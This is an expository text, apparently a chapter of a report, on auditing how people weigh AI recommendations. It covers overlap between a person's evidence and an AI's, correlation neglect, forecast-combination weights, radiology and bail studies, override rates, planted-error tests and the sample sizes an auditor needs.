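The clinicians and the AI in the knee study looked at the same scans, so an unclear image could mislead both. People and AI also share information in most other workplaces. A benefits officer and a fraud model both use the claimant's bank statements, and a loan officer and a credit model both use the applicant's income. Information overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. When it is high, a recommendation adds little to what the person knows, so they should usually give it less weight. None of the measures in the previous sections accounts for overlap, although it can change how each should be interpreted.

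### The best weight for two estimates with related errors

Suppose a loan officer and a bank's system each estimate how much an applicant can afford to borrow, and both are right on average. The officer's errors have a standard deviation of $1,000 and the system's $1,200. In hundreds of dollars, the variances are σH² = 100 and σA² = 144. The correlation between the errors, ρ, is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If the officer gives the system's estimate a weight of w, the variance of the final estimate's error is:

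variance = (1 − w)²σH² + w²σA² + 2w(1 − w)ρσHσA

The last term is the effect of the related errors. To find the weight with the lowest variance, take the derivative with respect to w and set it to zero:

best weight = (σH² − ρσHσA) / (σH² + σA² − 2ρσHσA)

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, traces this result to a 1969 article by Bates and Granger. In the example, the best weight falls quickly as the correlation rises. In the table, "typical error" means the standard deviation.

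| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the system | Typical error at the best weight | Typical error at a weight of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | $768 | $768 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | $904 | $906 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | $998 | $1,025 |
| 0.9 | −0.29 | $989 | $1,053 |

The auditor measures the officer's weight on advice as 0.4 whether the officer's errors are unrelated to the system's or correlated with them at 0.8. If the errors are unrelated, that weight is almost exactly right. If the correlation is 0.8, it produces an error of $1,025, and the officer would do better to ignore the system, because the officer's error alone is $1,000.

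The best weight is negative in the last row. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues) shows that the best weights fall outside the range from 0 to 1 when the correlation exceeds the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, which here is 0.83. The system then tends to make the same errors as the officer, but larger. If its estimate is higher than the officer's, both are probably too high, and the officer should adjust downward, away from the system's estimate.

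When the person and the AI are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5 at any correlation between their errors below 1, but averaging helps less as the correlation rises. If both have a typical error of $1,000, the average of their estimates has a typical error of $707 when the correlation is 0, $866 when it is 0.5 and $975 when it is 0.9, a reduction of only 2.5% in the last case.

Adding more systems doesn't help much either. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) gives the variance of the average of n equally accurate estimates as σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n], where σ² is the variance of each estimate and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten systems and a correlation of 0.8, this is 0.82σ², so the ten are equivalent to about 1.2 independent systems. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) also describes dependent sources as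 equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the systems share, for instance because they use the same outdated income data.

An auditor should not treat an estimated best weight as exact. Claeskens and colleagues explain that estimated weights often do worse than a simple average because errors in the weight add to the variance of the result. With a correlation of 0.4, the best weight gives a variance of 81.7 and a simple average gives 85. But if the auditor's estimate of the weight has a standard error of 0.2, and its error is unrelated to the errors in the two estimates, the variance rises by about 5.9 to 87.6, which is worse than the simple average.

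The correlation between the person's information and the AI's is sometimes unknown. For such cases, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, look for the strategy that performs best under the worst possible correlation. When there are two possible states and two possible actions, one such strategy uses a single source and ignores the rest. An officer who disregards a fraud score may therefore be cautious rather than stubborn, but ignoring the score gives up any benefit it would have brought under a more favorable correlation.

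### Combining probabilities

Suppose a benefits officer and a fraud model each start from even odds and conclude that a claim has an 80% chance of being fraudulent, or odds of 4 to 1. If their evidence is unrelated, the officer should multiply the two odds to get 16 to 1, or about 94%. If they have exactly the same evidence, the model's answer adds no information, and the officer should stay at 80%.

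*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models the cases in between. It treats evidence as a set of cues, such as a missing payslip or an unexplained deposit. The overlap, λ, is the fraction of the AI's cues that the person also has. A rational person raises their own odds and the AI's odds each to a power, which is the weight on that source, and multiplies the results. For two equally capable sources, both weights are 1/(1 + λ).

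| Overlap | Weight on each source | Combined odds | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 6.3 to 1 | 86% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

These weights are on a different scale from the weight on advice. A weight of 1 here means that the officer counts the AI's evidence in full, on top of their own. The weight on advice works badly for such judgments. When the officer and the model both start at 80%, the weight on advice is undefined, yet the officer should move to 86% if the overlap is a half. If the officer starts at 70% and the model's estimate is 80%, the officer should move to 90% if there is no overlap and to 82% if the overlap is a half. The weights on advice are then about 2.0 and 1.2, and truncating both to 1 would erase the difference.

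Two sources of information can also be worth more together than separately. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the value of an AI's information on its own from its value to someone who already has other information. Suppose an agency stops a payment only when the chance of fraud is at least 90%, and the officer and the AI each put it at 80%. Neither judgment alone would stop the payment, but the two combined would if they were independent. If they overlap by half, the combined chance is 86%, which is below the threshold, so the officer should pay.

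### Correlation neglect

Correlation neglect means treating two sources as independent when they share some evidence, which then counts twice. It can affect estimates as well as probabilities. Suppose a payslip, a bank statement and a tax record are equally reliable evidence of an applicant's income. The officer averages the payslip and the bank statement, while the system averages the bank statement and the tax record. If the officer then averages the two results, the bank statement gets half the weight and the other two documents get a quarter each, although a third each would be best.

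Giving the system more or less weight does not solve this. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) points out that any weight on a forecast applies to both its shared and its private information. To solve it, the officer would have to work out what the tax record showed and then average the three documents.

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people can do this. Participants estimated how many items an imaginary container held and earned more money for more accurate answers. Four computers, A to D, produced independent estimates. One group saw all four. The other group saw A's estimate and three averages: A with B, A with C, and A with D. In one task, the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best answer was their mean, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They knew how the averages were calculated, so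 they could recover the original estimates, but anyone who simply averaged the four numbers shown would answer 9.88.

Enke and Zimmermann report in their appendix that the median in the second group was 0.68, on a scale where 0 is the rational answer and 1 is full double counting. It was still 0.65 when the stakes were higher. Most people corrected for the overlap either completely or hardly at all, so the median doesn't describe a typical person.

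The neglect nearly disappeared in a simpler version with only two messages. It also became much rarer when the same participants saw both kinds of information, which drew their attention to the difference. Most people therefore seem able to do the arithmetic but don't notice that they need to. Benefits officers face a harder task than the participants did, because they seldom know which evidence determined the score and so can't subtract it.

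### When the person, the AI or the pair does best

In Amin and colleagues' model, the benefit of AI assistance is the value of the AI's new information minus the harm from using it badly. Assistance makes decisions worse when the harm exceeds the value. Kong and colleagues build on this model to work out who should decide. The table applies their formulas to an officer who is right on 80% of claims when working alone. With the AI, the officer ignores the overlap between their information entirely and counts the AI's evidence in full. The percentages in the table are the AI's accuracy by itself.

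| Overlap | Officer alone is best | Officer with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Never | Below 94% | Above 94% |
| 0.5 | Never | Below 86% | Above 86% |
| 0.7 | Below 70% | 70% to 83% | Above 83% |
| 0.9 | Below 77% | 77% to 81% | Above 81% |
| 1 | Below 80% | Only a tie at 80% | Above 80% |

When the officer's and the AI's information overlaps heavily, a weak AI makes the officer less accurate, because the officer counts the shared evidence twice and gets little new evidence to make up for it. A somewhat better AI can increase the harm, because it gives the officer more evidence to count twice. A rational person never loses accuracy by seeing the AI's evidence, so in this model the harm comes from how people use it.

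However, this officer would lose at most about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, even with complete overlap. Double counting can do more harm when the agency requires high certainty before stopping a payment. Suppose the threshold is 90%, and the officer and the AI both put the chance of fraud at 80% from the same evidence. The combined estimate should stay at 80%, but an officer who neglects the overlap believes it is 94% and stops the payment. An auditor who scores only whether the officer picked the more likely answer would miss this error.

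Kong and colleagues also allow for trust, the factor by which a person scales the AI's evidence up or down. Low trust reduces double counting, so it can compensate for neglect of the overlap. Suppose the overlap is a half and the officer ignores it, but gives the AI's evidence a third of its full weight. If the officer and the AI both start at 80%, the officer arrives at the right answer, 86%. But if the officer starts at 80% and the AI at 20%, their evidence should cancel out and leave 50%, and the officer ends at 72%. An auditor who raised the officer's trust to correct this error would introduce one in the first case, unless the officer also learned to allow for the overlap.

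Both models imply that if an AI draws its cues at random from a fixed pool, the share of those cues that people already have doesn't fall as the AI becomes more capable. Suppose there are 100 possible cues and the officer has 40. An AI with ten cues would share about four of them with the officer, and one with 50 would share about 20, so the officer would already have about 40% of the AI's cues in both cases. Real systems don't choose their evidence at random, but the example shows why greater accuracy doesn't by itself make an AI a better source of new information.

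### Radiologists and an older chest X-ray model

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested these ideas on 227 professional radiologists. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 that estimates the probability of various conditions from a chest X-ray. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, but the experiment varied whether they also saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. For each condition, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

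The researchers used three versions of the experiment, because each had a different weakness.

- In one, 159 radiologists read different patients under each of the four conditions, so memory could not affect the results, but nobody judged the same patient with and without the AI.
- In another, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of any patient.
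- In the last, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it, so a second look could explain some of the changes.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and when they saw its probabilities, their own estimates moved 18.3% closer to the AI's. Yet their accuracy did not improve on average, because the AI improved their judgments when it was confident that a condition was absent and made them worse when it was unsure, and these effects roughly cancelled out. The clinical history did help, reducing the average distance from the correct answer by 4%.

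The researchers estimated that the radiologists made two errors in using the AI. They gave its evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, when a rational person would give both a weight of 1. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray. Only the second error can explain why the AI sometimes made their decisions worse, because a person who moves too little in the right direction still improves.

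Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees strong signs of it on an X-ray and estimates the probability at 60%, while the AI's estimate is 30%. Taken alone, the AI's estimate is evidence for the condition, because it is above 10%. But a radiologist who sees strong signs should expect the AI to detect them too, so an estimate as low as 30% may be evidence against the condition. With the estimated weights, a radiologist who ignores this overlap in information moves from 60% up to 67%. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that in 22.5% of the readings, treating the evidence as independent would lead radiologists to change their estimate in the wrong direction. In those readings, seeing the AI's answer made the radiologists less accurate.

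The weights depend on the researchers' model of how people change their minds. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, fitted a model of the same type to 60,252 judgments about whether people in photographs were over 21, each recorded before and after an AI recommendation. Two other models fitted better on average. People changed their judgments most when the AI contradicted a confident judgment, whereas the radiology model predicts the largest changes among people who were unsure. The AI in the photograph experiment gave a verbal recommendation without a probability, so the result may not apply to the radiologists. Still, 0.26 is better treated as a summary of the radiologists' behaviour than as a rule they followed.

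The reference standard was the average judgment of five chest specialists, who also read the X-ray. If a tumour wasn't visible on the X-ray, the radiologist, the AI and the specialists could all miss it, and the study would count their wrong answers as correct. The main results held under several other reference standards, but these were also based on radiologists' readings.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and seldom to a radiologist who sees the AI's answer. That advice depends on radiologists continuing to make these errors. About 48% of them improved with the AI, and if all of them had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have been best handled by a radiologist with the AI. The advice could also be different with a current AI.

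### ChatBench and the weight people give a chatbot

Kong and colleagues applied their model to ChatBench, an experiment in which 643 people recruited online answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They analysed 2,199 pairs of answers, each pairing a person's own answer with the one they gave after seeing a chatbot's. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. The chatbots were GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b, which newer models have superseded.

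| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of people with the AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Estimated overlap | 0.07 | 0.13 |

People using GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone. The difference between people using Llama and Llama alone could be due to chance. The overlap varied more between topics than between chatbots. It was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and roughly zero in moral reasoning.

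On average, people gave the AI's evidence 0.285 of the weight a rational person would have given it (95% interval 0.246 to 0.322). This comparison is rather harsh on participants, because the researchers measured the AI's evidence by how often it answered each question correctly over up to 50 attempts, while participants saw only one response. Someone who doesn't know that a chatbot nearly always gets a particular question right has good reason to give its answer less weight.

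Kong and colleagues then simulated a rule that chose the answer more likely to be correct whenever the person and the AI disagreed. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real participants, and accuracy rose by 2.6 points. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the participants. The participants could read the chatbot's reasoning and sometimes spot a mistake, while the rule used only the person's confidence and the AI's record on the question.

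The experiment shows little about whether people notice overlap. With equally capable sources and an overlap of 0.1, a person fully aware of the overlap would give the AI a weight of 0.91, compared with 1 for a person who ignored it. The data rule out complete neglect but are consistent with a wide range of partial awareness. A better test would need an AI whose evidence overlaps much more with people's.

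### How shared evidence distorts the measures

Suppose an officer and a system are each right on 800 of 1,000 claims. How often their initial answers agree, and what we can conclude from that agreement, depend on how often they make the same mistakes.

| | Unrelated errors | Partly shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 720 | 800 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 120 | 200 |
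| Only the AI right | 160 | 80 | 0 |
| Only the officer right | 160 | 80 | 0 |
| Initial agreement | 68% | 84% | 100% |
| Share of agreements that are right | 94% | 86% | 80% |

Agreement is strong confirmation in the first column and no confirmation in the last, yet the agreement rate is highest in the last. An agency would therefore be wrong to cite that high rate as proof of reliability. A critic could also be wrong to attribute it to automation bias, because the officer gave these answers before seeing any recommendation.

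Sharing information also leaves fewer disagreements, and researchers use disagreements to calculate the switch fraction and the two correct-reliance rates. If officers keep 70% of the correct judgments that the AI contradicts, the 95% margin of error around that rate is about 7 percentage points in the first column and 10 in the second. The rate can't be calculated in the last column because there are no such cases.

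The remaining disagreements are also unusual. In an agency where the officer and the system have nearly the same file, they may disagree because the officer misread a date, so switching is right. In another agency, most disagreements may arise because the officer has telephoned the employer and has information the system lacks, so switching is usually wrong. Both agencies could have a switch fraction of 50%, even though officers switch too rarely in the first and too often in the second. Guo and colleagues' benchmark, which compares people's decisions with the best they could make from their information, could separate the two cases only if the auditor had recorded the telephone calls.

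The measured effect of a recommendation can also include the effect of a document shown with it. Suppose loan officers set an initial limit of $10,000 from an application form. They then see the system's recommendation of $16,000 together with the income records it used, and settle on $13,000, which gives a weight on advice of 0.5. If a control group sees the records without the recommendation and settles on $12,400, the records account for 0.4 of the 0.5 and the recommendation for only 0.1. A control group that only reconsidered the application form would not reveal this. Ideally, the officers should read every document before they give an initial judgment.

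People's decisions can correlate closely with an AI's output even when they receive no recommendation from it. Among X-rays with the same correct diagnosis, the radiologists who did not see the AI's probabilities still gave higher probabilities where the AI's were higher. A correlation between scores and decisions in an agency's log is therefore weak evidence that the scores influenced the decisions.

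Workplaces can also create overlap by passing the AI's answer through several people. Suppose the loan officer's errors are unrelated to the system's, and a manager averages the officer's final figure with the system's. If the officer has already moved 40% of the way to the system's figure, the system's total weight in the average is 0.7. The formula in *Recursive Organization Improvement* gives a typical error of $892, compared with $781 if the officer had never seen the recommendation. Two officers who saw the same score and both stopped a claim also do not provide two independent opinions.

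### Estimating the overlap

An auditor can start by comparing the system's inputs with the documents staff use. This takes little effort, but it doesn't measure how much each input contributes to the system's accuracy. A system may use 30 fields that staff also see, yet get most of its accuracy from one they don't see.

A better estimate requires unaided judgments, the AI's outputs and a reference standard for the same cases. For amounts, the auditor subtracts the correct figure from each estimate and calculates the correlation between the person's errors and the AI's. For yes-or-no decisions, the auditor counts the cases that both got wrong. In the table above, both would be wrong on 40 claims if their errors were unrelated. They are both wrong on 120, which gives a correlation of 0.5.

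Correlated errors do not prove that the two sides share evidence, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose the officer and the system are both always right on half the claims, and each is independently right on 60% of the other half. Both would be wrong on 80 claims in 1,000, twice the number expected from their overall accuracy if their errors were independent across all claims. Whatever causes this correlation, it affects how much their agreement proves. But the auditor should compare cases of similar difficulty before replacing the system's inputs to reduce the overlap in evidence.

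If the person and the AI both give probabilities, the auditor can estimate the overlap directly with Kong and colleagues' model. The auditor takes only cases with the same correct answer, converts the probabilities to log odds, and fits a line that predicts the person's log odds from the AI's. If the person's log odds rise by 0.3 on average when the AI's rise by 1, the overlap is 0.3. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions and on people reporting their confidence accurately.

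### Varying the evidence and the AI

To learn whether people allow for the overlap, and not just how large it is, a researcher can change what they see, as Agarwal and colleagues did with the clinical history. A bank could choose some test files at random and hide from its officers the statements that its system used. Officers who see the statements share more evidence with the system, so they should give its recommendation less weight.

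The comparison needs care because withholding a document also makes officers less accurate, which gives them another reason to rely on the system. Suppose the errors of officers with the statements have a variance of 100 and a correlation of 0.4 with the system's errors, which have a variance of 144. Without the statements, the variance of the officers' errors rises to 144 and the correlation falls to 0.1. The best weight on the system then rises from 0.35 to 0.50. Officers who give the system a weight of 0.4 in both conditions are not adjusting to the change, even though 0.4 is close to the average of the two best weights.

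The researcher can instead keep the files the same and pair the same people with different AIs. Suppose two fraud models are each as capable as the officers, with overlaps of 0.1 and 0.8. In Kong and colleagues' model, a rational officer would give them weights of 0.91 and 0.56. An officer who takes full account of the overlap but gives AI evidence only 30% of its proper weight would give them 0.27 and 0.17. One who ignores the overlap and applies the same discount would give both 0.30. An auditor who tested only one of the models could not tell low trust from awareness of the overlap.

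ChatBench was an imperfect version of this design because it assigned each person to only one chatbot. The two chatbots' overlaps were also too similar to produce a clear difference in the weights.

### Private information and constant weights

People are most useful as a check on an AI when they have information it lacks. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) propose that people tend to use naïve advice weighting, which means giving an algorithm's advice the same weight in every case. As a result, they follow the algorithm too closely when they have valuable private information and not closely enough when they have none.

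In this invented example, a manager predicts sales of two products and always moves each prediction halfway to the algorithm's. The manager knows that a promotion will add 300 sales of the first product, which the algorithm's prediction does not include.

| | Product with promotion | Product without promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's own prediction | 1,400 | 1,200 |
| Algorithm's prediction | 1,000 | 1,000 |
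| Manager's final prediction | 1,200 | 1,100 |
| Actual sales | 1,300 | 1,000 |
| Weight that would have been right | 0.25 | 1 |

The manager's average weight of 0.5 is not far from the average of the right weights, 0.63, but both predictions are off by 100. The manager would have predicted both correctly, at 1,300 and 1,000, by starting from the algorithm's figure and adding only the effect of the promotion.

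Balakrishnan and colleagues found the habit in an online experiment where participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. The habit increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing participants which features the algorithm used reduced the error by 25%, even though they still couldn't see how it combined them. In a third, the researchers encouraged participants to depart from the algorithm only based on their private information, and the error fell by 34%.

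Telling people what information the AI uses may not always stop them from treating its evidence as independent of their own. Agarwal and colleagues told radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray and showed them 50 examples of its output, but the radiologists still treated its evidence as independent. Having the clinical history, which the AI lacked, did not significantly change how far they moved towards the AI. This would be consistent with radiologists giving the AI a constant weight, although the history may have been informative for too few patients to change the average.

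An agency can test its own staff by adding relevant information that the system does not have, such as a letter from an employer, to a random half of its test files. If the letters are informative, officers should give the system less weight in those files, or reject its recommendation more often when the letter contradicts it. The agency should also include letters that support the recommendation, because otherwise officers could pass by rejecting the system's advice whenever they see a letter, without reading it.

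## Auditing a system in live use: override logs, planted errors and sample size

An agency that already uses an AI system usually has a log of recommendations and final decisions. It rarely has initial judgments, staff who work without the AI, or the right answer for every case. The override rate is easy to compute from the log, but it may be a poor test of whether staff really review the system's output.

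Suppose a system makes recommendations on 10,000 benefit claims a year and gets 500 of them (5%) wrong. A careful reviewer catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides 1% of the correct recommendations. A second reviewer overrides 4% of recommendations at random, and a third accepts every recommendation. The table shows the results if each reviewer handled all 10,000 claims.

| | Careful reviewer | Random overrides | Accepts everything |
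|---|---|---|---|
| Errors overridden, out of 500 | 300 | 20 | 0 |
| Correct recommendations overridden, out of 9,500 | 95 | 380 | 0 |
| Override rate | 3.95% | 4% | 0% |
| Final accuracy | 97.05% | 91.4% | 95% |

The first two reviewers override the AI at almost the same rate, but one is two percentage points more accurate than the AI and the other is 3.6 points less accurate. The reviewer who never overrides is more accurate than the one who overrides at random.

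An auditor who knows the AI's error rate can use the override rate to work out the fewest mistakes a reviewer could have made. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who overrides 1% can have caught at most a fifth of the errors, and one who overrides 12% must have rejected correct recommendations in at least 7% of cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, recommends comparing the two rates and argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. This inference requires enough cases. With a 5% error rate, a reviewer has a 36% chance of seeing no errors in 20 cases, but less than a 1% chance in 100.

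### Override rates in bail and employment decisions

Real reviewers with similar override rates can also differ greatly in skill. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations overall, including about 12% of those to release a defendant and more than half of those to detain one. Their legal objective was to release most defendants while limiting misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests).

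The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that lenient judges would not look worse just for releasing more people. They could not observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which is the selective labels problem again. To get around it, they relied on the court having assigned cases to judges almost at random.

Suppose judges who release 80% of defendants with low risk scores have a misconduct rate of 14% among those they release, and judges who release 90% have a rate of 15%. Extending this trend in a straight line to a release rate of 100% gives 16%, which estimates the misconduct rate if the algorithm released everyone in the group. If the group makes up 85% of all defendants, the auditor can compare this 16% with the misconduct rate of a judge who releases 85% of defendants overall. If that judge's rate is 18%, the judge did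 two percentage points worse than the algorithm.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides no better than random. Yet the more and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar defendants, so the log alone would not have been enough to identify the skilled ones. The skilled judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the others gave more to demographic factors such as race.

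These results depend on the extrapolation. When Angelova and colleagues replaced it with best-case and worst-case assumptions about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

An override rate also reflects the rules staff work under. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, analysed 130,705 decisions from 2022 by 892 caseworkers at Sweden's public employment service. For each jobseeker, an algorithm recommended either looking for work independently or joining a support programme.

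| Algorithm's recommendation | Decisions | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent job search | 118,618 | 9.3% |
| Support programme | 12,087 | 53.7% |
| All | 130,705 | About 13.5% |

Individual caseworkers' override rates ranged from about zero to 40%. Some overrides took more effort than others. Caseworkers had to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation of job search assistance, one of the programmes, and needed a committee's approval to provide it when the algorithm had recommended something else.

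Overrides can also be hard to identify, as in the Swedish records, which had no single entry for the caseworker's decision. Rambjer inferred many decisions from whether the jobseeker started a programme within three months, so a late start could look like a decision against a programme. Caseworkers could also correct a jobseeker's details and run the algorithm again. If a log keeps only the last recommendation, a caseworker who disagreed with the first one and changed the details will appear to have agreed. An auditor should therefore ask for every version of the recommendation.

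Jobseekers booked a time slot without knowing which caseworker they would get, so Rambjer could compare outcomes for jobseekers whose caseworkers overrode the algorithm more or less often. Overriding at the average rate, rather than never, lowered the share of jobseekers in full-time work after six months by 1.4 percentage points. The effect after 12 months was unclear.

However, when caseworkers rejected job search assistance because they thought the jobseeker would find work alone, the share who found work was 6.8 percentage points higher than Rambjer would expect from a random choice. Only 47 caseworkers gave this reason, and the comparison group was not a perfect match. Still, the result suggests that some caseworkers could predict who would find work and that many overrides had other aims, such as helping people the algorithm did not prioritise.

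### Scoring agreements as well as overrides

The first remedy is to find out which decisions were right. Overrides chosen at random will be right about as often as the AI is wrong, so the auditor can use the AI's error rate as a benchmark for the share of a reviewer's overrides that are correct. In the example of 10,000 claims, the AI's error rate was 5%, as was the share of random overrides that were correct. Of the careful reviewer's 395 overrides, 300 (76%) were correct.

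Scoring only the overrides leaves out the errors that the reviewer accepted. If a system makes 500 errors in a year and a reviewer makes only five overrides, all correct, the reviewer has a perfect override record but has missed 495 errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends checking a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

1. The auditor investigates all 395 overrides and finds that 300 corrected an error.
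2. The auditor investigates a random 500 of the 9,605 agreements and finds that 10 were wrong, or 2%.
3. Applying 2% to all the agreements gives about 192 missed errors.
4. The estimated catch rate is 300 / (300 + 192), or 61%.

Because the sample contained only ten missed errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate is wide, from about 46% to 76%. Investigating 2,000 agreements would narrow it to roughly 52% to 67%. The auditor can save some work by sampling more heavily where errors are likely, such as cases where the AI was unsure, and then weighting the results to match the full log.

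Like the expert panels in medical studies, the investigators should not see the recommendation, and they should not see the officer's decision either. They also need evidence beyond the original file, because from the file alone they would probably miss a forged payslip that both the officer and the system missed.

### Planting errors

Real errors are rare and take a lot of work to find, so the second remedy is to plant some. An agency can take closed claims whose correct outcome it knows, attach wrong recommendations, and put them in officers' queues, with a safeguard to keep real payments from changing. The auditor then counts how many of the errors the officers catch. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes the same measure for staff at AI companies who approve AI agents' proposals.

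Airports have used planted tests for years, although their security screeners search X-ray images themselves rather than review an AI's recommendations. The screening system adds pictures of weapons or bombs to images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

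The number of tests needed to tell good screeners from poor ones depends on how reliable the scores must be. Reliability here means the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. In the study, a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, required between 93 and 189 tests per screener, depending on the half-year. A reliability of 0.9, which is preferable when a low score has consequences for the person, required 357 to 728. The average screener saw about 345 tests in six months. An agency that plants ten errors a year per officer can therefore estimate a catch rate for its staff as a whole, but has too little data to justify disciplining anyone over their score.

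The researchers then compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the planted images also did better on the covert tests, so the scores were informative. But they overstated how often screeners caught real items. Screeners caught 79% of the covert items and a larger share of the planted images, around 90% on average in the later years. Buser and colleagues suggest that some planted images look unrealistic and are easy to spot. Scores also rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they had seen the same images before. As more screeners approached a perfect score, the planted images became less useful for telling them apart.

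The screeners knew they were being tested, but not which bags contained a test. Officers who know they are being tested may check more carefully, which is good for claimants but means that the result describes how they work under testing. Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people are better at finding things that occur often. If an AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the agency adds errors to 3% of them, officers see about 30 times as many errors as they would without the tests.

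The measured catch rate also depends on the mix of planted errors. Suppose officers catch 80% of obvious errors, such as a recommendation based on the wrong person's file, and 30% of subtle ones. If 80% of the planted errors are obvious, the measured catch rate is 70%. If only 20% of the system's real errors are obvious, the real rate is 40%. An auditor can correct for this by recording each error's type and reweighting, but first needs a sample of real errors to learn how common each type is. Comparing planted and real errors also shows whether the tests are too easy, though easy tests may still be useful for tracking changes over time.

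An accidental fault in a live system can show whether staff catch its errors. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline where a glitch made the tool show some staff incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. This is evidence that they used other information to catch some errors in real work, when they didn't know that anyone would study those cases.

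### Withholding the AI from a random sample

An agency can measure the system's influence by withholding the recommendation on a random sample of cases, using the design described earlier. Scored agreements and planted errors do not show what officers would have decided without the system.

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, report a trial of this kind in child protection, with 4,681 observations. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of being placed in foster care. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions.

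Children whose cases were reviewed with the tool available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the comparison group. Teams investigated more of the children at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health, but they did not investigate more of the children with high scores, and the overall investigation rate did not change. Meeting notes suggest that the score led teams to pay more attention to other information, such as changes in the family's circumstances.

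An auditor who measured influence by how closely the investigations followed the scores would have missed this benefit, because the recommendation improved decisions without making people follow it more. The researchers found the improvement by comparing children's later health, as well as the teams' decisions, with and without the recommendation.

The comparison group in this trial received the service families had before the tool existed. Withholding an established system can be riskier. A hospital should not hide a warning about a dangerous combination of drugs to see whether doctors notice the danger themselves. An agency can leave such cases out of the test, but the results then don't apply to those cases. It can also ask staff for an initial judgment and then show them the recommendation before anything takes effect, so each claimant still gets the benefit of the system.

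### How many errors an auditor needs

The precision of a catch rate depends on the number of errors, not the number of cases. If the AI is right 95% of the time, 1,000 cases contain about 50 errors. A catch rate of 60% then has a standard error of:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.069, or about 7 percentage points

The 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 46% to 74%, even if the auditor knows the right answer in all 1,000 cases. Reducing the margin to five points either way requires about 370 errors, or 7,400 cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 60% after training, an auditor needs about 385 errors before the training and 385 after it.

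Planting 370 errors is easier than investigating 7,400 claims, but if each test takes an officer ten minutes, the tests still take about 62 hours of work.

All these figures assume that each error is an independent test. As in the medical reader studies, this assumption fails when a few reviewers handle most of the cases, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova) found that senior workers at a child abuse hotline were far more likely than junior ones to refer a case for investigation, even when the algorithm gave the same score.

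A standard correction divides the number of errors by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (errors per reviewer − 1) × correlation

The correlation measures how much more alike results from the same reviewer are than results from different reviewers. The following example assumes a correlation of 0.1 and a catch rate of 60%.

| Errors | Reviewers | Design effect | Equivalent independent errors | Standard error |
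|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 6.9 points |
| 50 | 5 | 1.9 | 26 | 9.5 points |
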